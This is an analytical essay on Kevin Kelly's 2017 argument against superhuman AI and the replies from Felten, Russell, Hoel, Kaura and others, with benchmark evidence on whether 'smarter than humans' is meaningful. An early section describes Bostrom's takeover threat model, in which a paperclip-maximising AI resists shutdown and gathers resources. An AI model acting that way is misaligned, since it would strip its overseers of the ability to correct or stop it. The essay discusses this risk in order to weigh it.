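# Kevin Kelly's "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" and the replies to it

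## Kelly's essay and the argument it opposed

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* is an April 2017 essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine Wired. It is about the fear that artificial intelligence will so far surpass people that it takes control of the world or wipes them out. Kelly argues that both this fear and the hope that a machine will solve everybody's problems rest on five assumptions for which nobody has produced evidence. Computer scientists, bloggers and members of LessWrong, a web forum devoted largely to reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI, wrote replies. Readers often pair the essay with a 2016 talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who attacked the same fear with different arguments.

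### The argument Kelly was answering

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a paper about what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that could outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion", a term still used in much the same sense for a feedback loop in which AI designs better AI, so that capability rises far past the human level.

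Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built a book-length case on that idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Kelly singles out by name. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. How fast one might arrive depends, on his account, on a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

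Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Past some point the system supplies most of it, and each gain then increases the effort available for the next. If effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is a constant, R, then dI/dt = cI/R, where c is also a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, because the easy improvements run out first, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around the human level, but that does not follow from the equation.

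The danger comes from the machine's goals, not from its speed alone. Bostrom relies here on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. It couldn't make them if it were switched off or ran out of metal, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown and to gather resources. Nearly any other goal would give it the same reasons.

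A superintelligent machine could harm people without malice. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport relays a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has made the argument for decades, that people who build a skyscraper where an anthill stood have nothing against ants. If the machine is much more capable than its makers, they may not get a second chance to set its goals. Bostrom therefore treats superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

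### Publication, and the panel of nine

Kelly, a technology writer, had edited and published the Whole Earth Review, according to the author's note in a 2017 reprint of *The Myth of a Superhuman A.I*. His book *The Inevitable*, about the trends he expected to shape the next two decades, was a bestseller in 2016. The essay first appeared in Backchannel, an online technology magazine linked to Wired, according to Long Now, a foundation Kelly helped start. A Wired copy dated 25 April 2017 is titled *The AI Cargo Cult* and subtitled "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". Two days later, Kelly posted the text on his own site, The Technium, with "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" as its only title.

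Kelly opens with the question audiences ask him most often, which is whether AIs will take all our jobs and resources and make humans extinct. He writes that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, Sam Harris and Bill Gates all think this could very likely happen, and that a panel of nine experts at a recent conference agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away.

Kelly names neither the conference nor the panellists. He very probably meant the January 2017 gathering at Asilomar, California. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (The New York Times, 2018) describes it as a private meeting of the field's leading figures. The programme published by its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, includes a session called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" with exactly nine panellists: Bart Selman, David Chalmers, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Nick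 Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil, Stuart Russell, Sam Harris and Demis Hassabis. Max Tegmark moderated, according to Sam Harris's page on the *Superintelligence* panel (2017). Three of the five worried people in Kelly's first paragraph were therefore on that stage, which strengthens the match, but it remains an inference.

If this was the panel, the panelists' agreement is weak evidence of what the whole field believed. Bostrom and Tallinn had founded institutes to study such risks. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who both doubted that superintelligence was near, sat on a different panel earlier the same day. The session's question in the programme was also conditional: *if* somebody develops human-level general AI, what are the likely outcomes?

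### Five assumptions and five "heresies"

In the body of the essay, Kelly lists the assumptions he finds behind the expectation that a superhuman AI will arrive soon. He counters them with a list of his own claims, which he calls heresies and thinks are better supported.

| | Assumption Kelly rejects | Kelly's "heresy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
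| 2 | People will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| 3 | Silicon can support human intelligence | Cost will constrain any emulation of human thinking in another medium |
| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

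The heresy in the top row does not contradict the assumption beside it, although the layout presents all five rows as opposing pairs. The assumption is about growth and the heresy is about dimensions, so either could be true or false regardless of the other. Intelligence might have a hundred dimensions and still be growing exponentially along each of them. Kelly replies to the claim about growth in the fourth part of the essay, among his remarks on limits, where he says he asked experts for evidence of an exponential and got none. The row on silicon is also mismatched, because the assumption is that something can be done and Kelly mostly answers that it would be too slow or too expensive to be worth doing.

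Some of the assumptions are stronger than Bostrom's argument requires. A machine could outclass its makers even if its improvement had a limit. His feedback loop also doesn't require AI to have been improving exponentially in 2017, since the loop starts only when AI is doing much of the design work itself. The optimistic belief about solving our problems is more typical of people who look forward to superintelligence than of people who fear it.

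The list also omits goals. Kelly disputes how capable machines can become and how much capability can achieve by itself, but not that a vastly capable machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. Cegłowski addresses that part of the argument.

### The cargo cult and the many minds

Near the end, Kelly compares belief in superhuman AI to cargo cults, the source of the essay's other title. During the Second World War, he writes, islanders in Micronesia saw aircraft for the first time, received food and goods from them, and formed cults that prayed for the planes to return. (The best-known cargo cults are further south, in Melanesia.) He suggests that people a century from now may see believers in superhuman AI the same way, waiting decade after decade for a delivery that never comes.

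Kelly's comparison of the belief in superhuman AI to a cargo cult adds little as an argument. He says the belief is closer to a myth than to a forecast if it rests on five assumptions with no basis in evidence, so the comparison is only as good as the five claims that precede it. It also fits the hopeful version of the belief much better than the fearful one, since the islanders wanted the planes to land.

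Kelly's alternative to the myth predates the essay. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), he described human intelligence as a society of intelligences that fills a small corner of what is possible. The 2017 essay adds an analogy with aviation. People started from flapping wings but ended up with propellers bolted to a fixed wing, which no animal uses to fly. Kelly expects artificial thinking to develop in the same way, into hundreds of new species of mind that are "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily superior to us. He compares this to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago, rather than to a nuclear explosion.

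Kelly lists 26 possible minds to show how varied minds could be. They include a slow one with an enormous memory, a hive that does not know it is a hive, and one so slow that fast minds cannot see it. The list also includes a general problem-solver without self-awareness, a mind like a human one but faster, and a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a yet greater mind, and so on. The last is almost exactly how Good described his ultraintelligent machine, though Kelly offers the list as an alternative to that idea. Kelly may have meant these minds only as things one can imagine. But if such minds are possible, having many kinds of mind does not protect against the kind that worried Bostrom, and the disagreement is about how likely that kind is.

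### What Kelly conceded

Kelly does not rule out superhuman AI, despite his title. He says that he could be wrong, that somebody might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", though he thinks it highly unlikely. He calls superhuman AI a remote existential threat worth considering. He also shares the wider aims of OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, and others worried about the threat, who want to engineer friendly AIs and work out how to give them values that match ours.

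Kelly opposes letting the threat of superhuman AI guide policy, and he compares it to the threat of an asteroid strike. An impact would be a catastrophe and its probability is above zero, so he thinks people should support the B612 Foundation, which works on detecting and deflecting asteroids. But he does not think the threat should determine what they do about climate change, space travel or city planning.

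This is a sensible way to treat a small risk, but it requires an estimate of the probability, and Kelly gives none. Astronomers can estimate the odds of an asteroid impact from orbits and craters, but there is no similar record for superhuman AI. "Greater than zero" could mean one chance in a million or one in twenty. Someone who believed the odds were one in twenty would agree with nearly every sentence of Kelly's concession but reject the asteroid comparison.

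### Reception

A writer at The New Atlantis who admitted to being no great fan of Kelly's futurism also praised the piece, calling it "a great essay" because Kelly resists treating intelligence as one bounded thing that a mind has more or less of. The writer had a moral worry too, that people who rank minds on a single scale have often gone on to rank the minds' worth, and might do so again with machines at the top.

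Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed Kelly's essay in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* on the Princeton CITP blog, using it as his example of an unconvincing argument against superintelligence. He thought it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours, quite possibly within the lifetimes of people then living, though he did not think a singularity was imminent.

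### What Kelly has said since

Kelly has kept writing about AI since the rise of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and has not retracted the essay. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024 and still considered sound nine months later, he repeats that intelligence is not a ladder and that no AI will think like a human. He also repeats his point about growth, writing that only the inputs are exponential. A modest improvement in reasoning, he says, takes exponentially more data and computing power, so "we have time". In The Technium's *Swarm Intelligence*, he still forecasts that in fifty years there will be countless small interacting AIs rather than one huge one. He has also bet the writer Craig Mod that robots will not beat the best human basketball players by 2040, partly because combining many skills in one machine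 forces trade-offs.

Kelly's position has since shifted, mostly on what machines can already do. *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) divides human-like intelligence into knowledge reasoning, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. Kelly writes that LLMs already greatly exceed humans at knowledge reasoning. They have only a partial grasp of the physical world and do not learn on the job, which he says is why they had not replaced workers by February 2026. This formally agrees with the 2017 essay, which allowed that machines beat people on certain dimensions. But the essay's examples were a calculator's arithmetic and a search engine's memory. Knowledge reasoning is one dimension that includes answering questions, doing research, working through intellectual problems and completing digital tasks, which is a large part of what people meant by "smarter than humans".

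Kelly comes closest to revising his argument in *Without a theory of intelligence*, a piece on The Technium also from 2026. He lists what nobody yet knows about intelligence, including whether it has one dimension or many. In 2017 he had answered that question flatly, and his first heresy depends on the answer.

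## Whether "smarter than humans" means anything if intelligence has many dimensions

Kelly's first heresy is the most ambitious of the five. If "smarter than humans" is meaningless, no evidence could show that it applied to a machine, and Kelly would hardly need the other four heresies.

### Ladders, squirrels and calculators

Kelly begins with evolution, from which he infers that intelligence can't be ranked on a ladder. In the text on The Technium, he uses a chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas to replace the evolutionary ladder many people still picture, which runs from fish through reptiles and mammals up to us. The chart places the beginning of life at the centre of a disk and today's species around the rim. Humans share the rim with cockroaches, ferns and bacteria because all of them come from an equally long line of successful reproduction.

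This inference is weak because distance from the centre of the disk measures time, not ability. The tortoise's ancestors have been evolving for as long as the cheetah's, yet the tortoise is slower.

Kelly's comparison of animals is better evidence. He asks how one would rank eight very different species by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says science offers no such ranking. Zoologists have many measures for many kinds of cognition. Kelly allows that the animals might share some underlying general intelligence, but nobody has a metric for it. He writes that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. He gives no source for that figure, but his argument would hold with a much smaller one. Calculators are similarly better than us at arithmetic but not at other kinds of thinking.

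Kelly expects AIs to pass us on many more dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better". He compares them to physical machines, none of which can beat an average person at everything after 200 years of industry. His prediction is a forecast about engineering, and it doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

Kelly has since elaborated on the premise. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (The Technium, 2025), he describes intelligence as a compound of many cognitive elements. He made a draft table with ChatGPT that lists 49 of them, and he suspects that some overlap and many more are missing.

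### Why "smarter" can survive many dimensions

In his reply on the Princeton CITP blog, Ed Felten leaves open whether intelligence has many dimensions. Psychologists have long argued about this, and machine intelligence might turn out either way. But he says bluntly that it is incorrect to conclude that "smarter" is meaningless if intelligence does have many dimensions.

Felten uses baseball as a counterexample. A center fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, and hit accurately and hard. Those are different skills, yet every major league center fielder is far better at the position than Felten, because they all beat him at each skill.

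The general idea is dominance. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Here are three minds with invented scores out of ten:

| Invented scores | Memory | Arithmetic | Planning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Mind B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Mind C | 9 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A dominates B. Suppose an overall score gives each dimension a weight of zero or more. A's lead over B is then 3 times the weight on memory, plus 0 times the weight on arithmetic, plus 3 times the weight on planning, plus 2 times the weight on language. No term in that sum can be negative, so A can't score lower than B overall. Conversely, if B had beaten A on even one dimension, putting all the weight on that dimension would have ranked B higher. So if two minds' scores differ on at least one dimension, A dominates B exactly when every non-negative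 weighting ranks A at least as high, and nobody needs to decide which weighting is right.

A does not dominate C, because C has the better memory. But if the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, C scores higher than A only when memory gets more than six-sevenths (about 86%) of the total weight. Someone who calls A smarter than C is therefore assuming that memory is not nearly all of intelligence, which most people would grant. Between B and C the threshold is 52%, so which of them is smarter depends on what the speaker cares about.

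A commenter under Felten's post reasonably asked whether we know the components of intelligence as well as we know the component skills of a center fielder. Dominance depends on which components are listed, so no human dominates a squirrel if the list includes remembering where acorns are.

### How often one mind dominates another

If the abilities on a long list are unrelated, one mind will rarely beat another on all of them. For two random minds compared on d independent dimensions, with no ties, the chance that the first wins on every dimension is 2^(−d). The second has the same chance, so the chance that either beats the other on every dimension is 2^(1−d). That is one half for two dimensions, about 0.2% for ten, and roughly one in 281 trillion for Kelly's 49 elements.

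So Kelly would be right in practice if abilities were independent. But if half the variation in each of ten abilities comes from a common factor and half is specific to that ability, one mind is better at all ten when its common advantage exceeds each of its ten specific disadvantages. If abilities are normally distributed, these eleven quantities have the same distribution, so the chance that the common one is the largest is 1/11. Either mind could be the better one, which doubles the chance to 2/11, or about 18%. If the common factor accounts for 70% of the variation, the chance is about a third. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how strongly abilities correlate.

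A commenter on LessWrong compared intelligence to physical fitness. One person may be the better sprinter and another the better high jumper, but the two skills correlate closely enough that we can talk roughly about how fit somebody is. The commenter expected the same of machines. A learning method that can tell dogs from teapots can usually learn to tell chickens from cupcakes too, and making one that fails only on cats would take extra work. Another member objected that most neural networks of the time were useless outside the task they had been trained for, and so illustrated Kelly's view well.

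Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, similarly defends intelligence as an ordinary fuzzy concept, comparing it to strength. When a commenter dismissed the comparison, he pointed to the correlations he had given between different measures of strength. A rower and a rock climber are strong in different ways, and there may be no answer to which is stronger, but both are stronger than a toddler. One of his readers accepted this but added that it shows only that greater intelligence is possible, not that an intelligence explosion is coming.

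### The chimpanzee's problem

The argument for fearing superhuman AI also doesn't depend on a machine beating humans on every dimension of intelligence. Felten noted that all five of Kelly's heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because a machine can outperform us without being humanlike or unlimited.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies Kelly's reasoning to chimpanzees, which he says probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By that reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" means nothing. Russell writes that this is little comfort to chimpanzees, which survive because humans allow it.

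The reply works even if the memory finding is wrong, because Kelly's own squirrel example would serve as well. It shows that one species can decide another's fate without being better at every kind of thinking. It doesn't show that any machine will gain that position over us, and human power over other animals depends heavily on language and accumulated culture as well as on individual brains. Still, Kelly needed the worry to go away once machines are described as "different, not smarter", and describing humans that way wouldn't make chimpanzees any safer from us.

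Alexander endorsed the argument in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2020), as a case of showing that an opponent's reasoning proves too much. He regretted only that Russell had left out *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody that makes the same sort of case against machines ever becoming larger than people. (Larger in height, or in volume?)

The blogger Kaura reaches a similar conclusion by counting fewer dimensions. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, which also discusses Kelly's claims about trade-offs, Kaura proposes counting only the skills an agent uses to predict and influence the world. This excludes acorn memory and most of what makes the animals hard to rank. Kaura admits that we don't know very well which skills to count. That matters less than it seems to, because the danger depends on whether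 a machine has enough of them, even if nobody can name them beforehand.

### One number for every mind

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed a way in 2007 to put all agents on a single scale. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argued along similar lines to Kelly, suggested it as one good formal definition of intelligence. The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Any two agents can be compared by their scores. An agent that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in at least one, scores higher.

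The weighting treats simple environments as the most important. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much, so skill at living in a city, which would take a very long program to specify, adds almost nothing to the total. The measure also assumes that success can be written as a reward. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the choice of language can change who ranks above whom. Nobody can compute K in general, so people can only approximate the score. The measure proves that a single scale for intelligence is possible, but hardly that people mean this scale when they call someone smart.

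The best recent defence of Kelly's premise is *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but they see no principled way to sort and weight the very many possible goals and environments. One model might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, they write, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Using humans as the yardstick doesn't help, because humans are very bad at some tasks, such as sensing electric fields in water, and there is no obvious reason to choose humans over apes as the standard.

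Commercial AI rankings show the problem on a small scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published the weights of its Intelligence Index in June. The heaviest of the ten components was GDPval-AA, at 20%. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes a version 5.0 that drops GDPval-AA and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Both versions are reasonable, but the same model could rank higher or lower in one than in the other.

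Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few humans would make. They warn sceptics against reading too much into the failures. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, and nobody treats our susceptibility to optical illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence. They also argue that enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from a high score on an IQ test.

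They think a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything is much less likely than one with an uneven mix of strengths and gaps, but they grant that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". Like ranking A above C in the invented table, this judgment requires only that plausible weightings broadly agree, and Kelly's slogan doesn't allow for it.

### Correlations among AI models

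The research group Epoch AI checked how far AI abilities go together by comparing how 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) ranked AI models. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If skills such as maths and coding were unrelated, the last figure would be near zero.

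Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The analysis included benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and it filled in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced maths.

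AI models could improve across the board for either of two reasons. A single underlying ability may drive everything, or there may be many separate abilities that developers pay to improve all at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, which would fit Kelly's picture of distinct modes of thought. But separate abilities would not restore his conclusion, because models would keep improving across the board for as long as developers kept paying.

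A more mundane explanation is that newer models are better at everything, so any sample spanning several years will show high correlations. Krakauer (2026) tested this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using 19 models and five benchmarks. A single component explained 90% of the variation, and still explained 77% after Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark. In tests on people, the figure is typically 40–60%.

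Krakauer nonetheless sees models diversifying into a "society of minds", a phrase Kelly also uses. The evidence for that is weak. The share explained by one component drops to 64% among models released from late 2024 onwards, but there are only four of them. Krakauer also removes the main component and finds an average correlation of −0.24 between what remains of the five scores. Five remainders that sum to nearly zero must have an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like, so this is very weak evidence of diversification. Other studies differ on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found one.

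All of these correlations are among AI systems, mostly language models trained on overlapping text. They help rank models against each other but not against people, whose strengths may be different. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, and many models have shown the opposite pattern.

Kelly's case is stronger against claims about how much smarter an AI is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. If so, "twice as smart" has no clear meaning, and neither does the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially. This objection doesn't apply to dominance, which depends only on the order of the scores on each dimension.

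### How uneven the profiles remain

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human cognition. Each ability counts for 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
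| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the ten abilities on this list, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on seven and level on three, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 in front. "Smarter than GPT-4" is plainly meaningful here, although Kelly's slogan implies that it isn't.

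The comparison with people is mixed. GPT-5 reached the top of the scale in mathematics and in reading and writing, but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The top of the scale is a highly proficient adult, so it can't measure how far a model exceeds that level. Hendrycks and colleagues advise publishing the whole profile of scores, since a system could score 90 overall and still have something like amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because strength in one area can hide a complete absence in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 zero, the same as GPT-4.

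GPT-5 was an old model by late 2026, but newer models also have uneven profiles. One of Artificial Analysis's tests measures how many factual questions a model gets right and, separately, how often it guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate, at 67%, and the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as the least prone to guessing, at 1%. So Claude Fable 5.1 was not better than MiniCPM5-1B on both measures. Still, nobody would call MiniCPM5-1B smarter, and a program could avoid guessing entirely by answering "I don't know" to every question.

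Kelly himself seems to find the word "smart" hard to avoid. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, he allows that human workers may be "not as smart" as the AI agents that have yet to replace them.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a test that would meet Kelly's strict standard. The test compares a system with a sample of people on ten separate faculties and checks whether the system beats the median person, or reaches the 99th percentile, on all of them. A stronger version requires the system to match or beat the best human score on every faculty. A system that passed this version would rank at least as high as everyone in the sample, however the ten faculties were weighted.

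## Trade-offs, hardware, limits and experiments: Kelly's other four claims

Kelly's other four heresies are narrower than the first, and they are easier to test because they concern what machines can do and how quickly, whatever "smarter" means.

### Generalists and specialists

Kelly thinks human minds are not general-purpose. He writes on The Technium that human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He argues that machines will have to specialise too, because nobody can optimise every dimension at once. A mind built like a Swiss army knife would do many things passably, but a specialist would do each of them better.

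That compares one machine with another, whereas people who fear superintelligence are comparing machines with humans. A general program that lost to the best chess engine could still beat the human world champion.

Erik Hoel gave Kelly's rule a mathematical basis in a July 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective. He cited David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem, under which no search or learning method beats any other when their performance is averaged over all possible problems.

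A small example shows why. Three objects each carry a label, 0 or 1. A learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. One learner always copies the second label, and another, the contrarian, always predicts its opposite.

| Labels seen | Third label could be | Copier predicts | Contrarian predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
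| 1, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are eight possible labellings, two per row. Each learner is right about one of the two in every row, so each is right in four cases out of eight. Any other rule would do equally well, since the labels seen never rule out either answer.

But this average counts all eight labellings equally. Suppose instead that objects tend to be alike, so that 000 and 111 each come up 30% of the time and the other six labellings share the remaining 40%. The copier is now right about 73% of the time and the contrarian about 27%. The real world has such regularities, or nobody could learn anything from experience. A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite the theorem.

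Hoel knows this and says he doesn't want to rely on the proof. He prefers a looser "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, learning and engineering, by which a gain in one place brings a loss elsewhere. He compares superintelligence to an organism that is hardier than a tardigrade, multiplies faster than bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas. He argues that nobody could build such an organism, even though anyone can define it. His evidence from AI was a set of game-playing programs, none of which did well across a full range of computer games.

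The principle is plausible for a design that is close to the limit of what is possible. Further from the limit, a design can improve in several ways at once, as when a new phone has a better camera, more memory and a faster chip than an old one. So the argument works only if human minds are near the limit.

Kaura's reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, mostly argues that the trade-offs that limit human brains probably don't limit machines. A brain has to save energy, shed heat and fit through a birth canal. Cortical neurons couldn't be much smaller without misfiring at random. Evolution also selected people for getting on with a group, sometimes at the expense of reasoning well. A machine has none of these needs and could trade them all for greater intelligence. It might also switch between styles of thinking as the task changed, while a person has to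 use the same brain for everything.

Kaura also uses Kelly's superorganism example against him, arguing that human civilisation comes fairly close to being one. Tardigrades survive things we can't, but we can clear them from a square kilometre, and they can't do the same to us.

The biology is good evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show by how much, and Kaura admits that nobody knows where the trade-offs for machines begin. A commenter under the post defended part of Kelly's case, arguing that if any capable mind has to be a large assembly of partly specialised parts, developers will improve it piece by piece, and one system is less likely to leap ahead of the rest. That would make I. J. Good's intelligence explosion less likely, though machines could still overtake people gradually.

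In a note later added to his essay, Hoel concedes that single systems now do very well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that two leaders of the field had the same dispute in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

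Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game.

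LeCun and three co-authors answered a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. They also give an engineering reason to specialise, called negative transfer. Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity. They don't expect the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry.

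They are right about the sliver, but it contains everything people have ever cared about doing. They also accept that one system can match specialists if it sends each query to a specialised part of the model. From outside, such a system would look like the do-everything mind that Kelly ruled out. In place of AGI, they propose building an AI that can learn to exceed humans at *any* task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do, a goal that would worry anyone who is worried about Bostrom's superintelligence.

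### Silicon, neurons and real time

Kelly's third heresy is that cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another medium. He uses it to challenge the Church–Turing thesis, which dates from 1936 papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing (Kelly dates it to 1950). The thesis is that a simple idealised machine, reading and writing symbols on an endless tape, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following definite rules. Turing also showed that one such machine can imitate any other. So if thinking is a kind of computation, which the thesis does not establish, a computer could in principle do it.

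Kelly objects that no real computer has an endless tape or unlimited time. Two very different machines may eventually compute the same thing, but one may take much longer, which matters in real life. He concludes that equivalent thinking needs an equivalent substrate, the physical material that runs the computation, and that very human-like thought needs something like human tissue. At that point, he says, it would be cheaper to make a human, which takes nine months.

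He is right that the thesis guarantees nothing about speed. But if two substrates differ in speed, either could be faster. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier post by Kelly, puts neurons at about 200 firings a second and computer chips at two billion steps, a ratio of ten million. If imitating one step of a neuron took a million chip steps in sequence, the imitation would still run ten times faster than the brain. This calculation is generous to chips because it assumes there are enough of them to imitate some 90 billion neurons at once and no delay in moving data between them. The brain's parallelism is a real advantage, as Kaura concedes, but Kelly gives no figures to show that the brain would be faster.

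The nine-month figure is also misleading, because a surgeon or an engineer takes more than twenty years to produce, and the next one takes just as long. The first copy of an AI system may cost a lot, but after that the developer only has to copy the software and find hardware to run it.

More importantly, a dangerous machine doesn't need to think like a human. Kaura grants that silicon might always be inefficient at imitating a brain, including its noise, but argues that an AI only has to predict and influence the world. Kelly partly agrees, because he expects silicon minds to be complex and unlike ours and calls that difference their main asset. His own comparison with aircraft, which outfly birds without flapping, is a reason not to be reassured by the difference.

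### How high the ceiling is

Kelly's fourth heresy is that intelligence can't be infinite, because nothing else physical is. He gives temperature, space, time and speed as examples, though cosmologists don't know whether space is finite. He then asks why the limit shouldn't be human intelligence, or slightly above it.

Russell lists the argument from finitude among those that "hardly merit refutation". The reader of Hoel's essay who brought up lizards explained that speed has a limit too, the speed of light, and machines can still be very fast. Light travels about thirty million times faster than a good sprinter. Kelly's question of whether humans are the limit is fair, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the maximum for any possible mind were the level reached by a brain that has to fit through a birth canal.

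Kurzweil had also told Kelly years before that his opponents' case didn't depend on anything being infinite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that the "singularity" was a metaphor for the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are very large but not infinite, and past which it is hard to see.

### Whether performance grows exponentially

In the same heresy, Kelly made the testable claim that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially in 2017 but that its power was not doubling at any regular interval.

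One of the experts he had asked was Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of exponential progress. Kurzweil told him that AI improves by levels, each of which needs exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. If each level took ten times the computing power of the last, and computing power doubled every year, AI would gain one level every 3.3 years, so its progress would be linear. Kelly took this as close to an admission that there was no explosion. But Kurzweil thought his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 still looked safe even at this steady pace, because only a few levels remained below the human neocortex.

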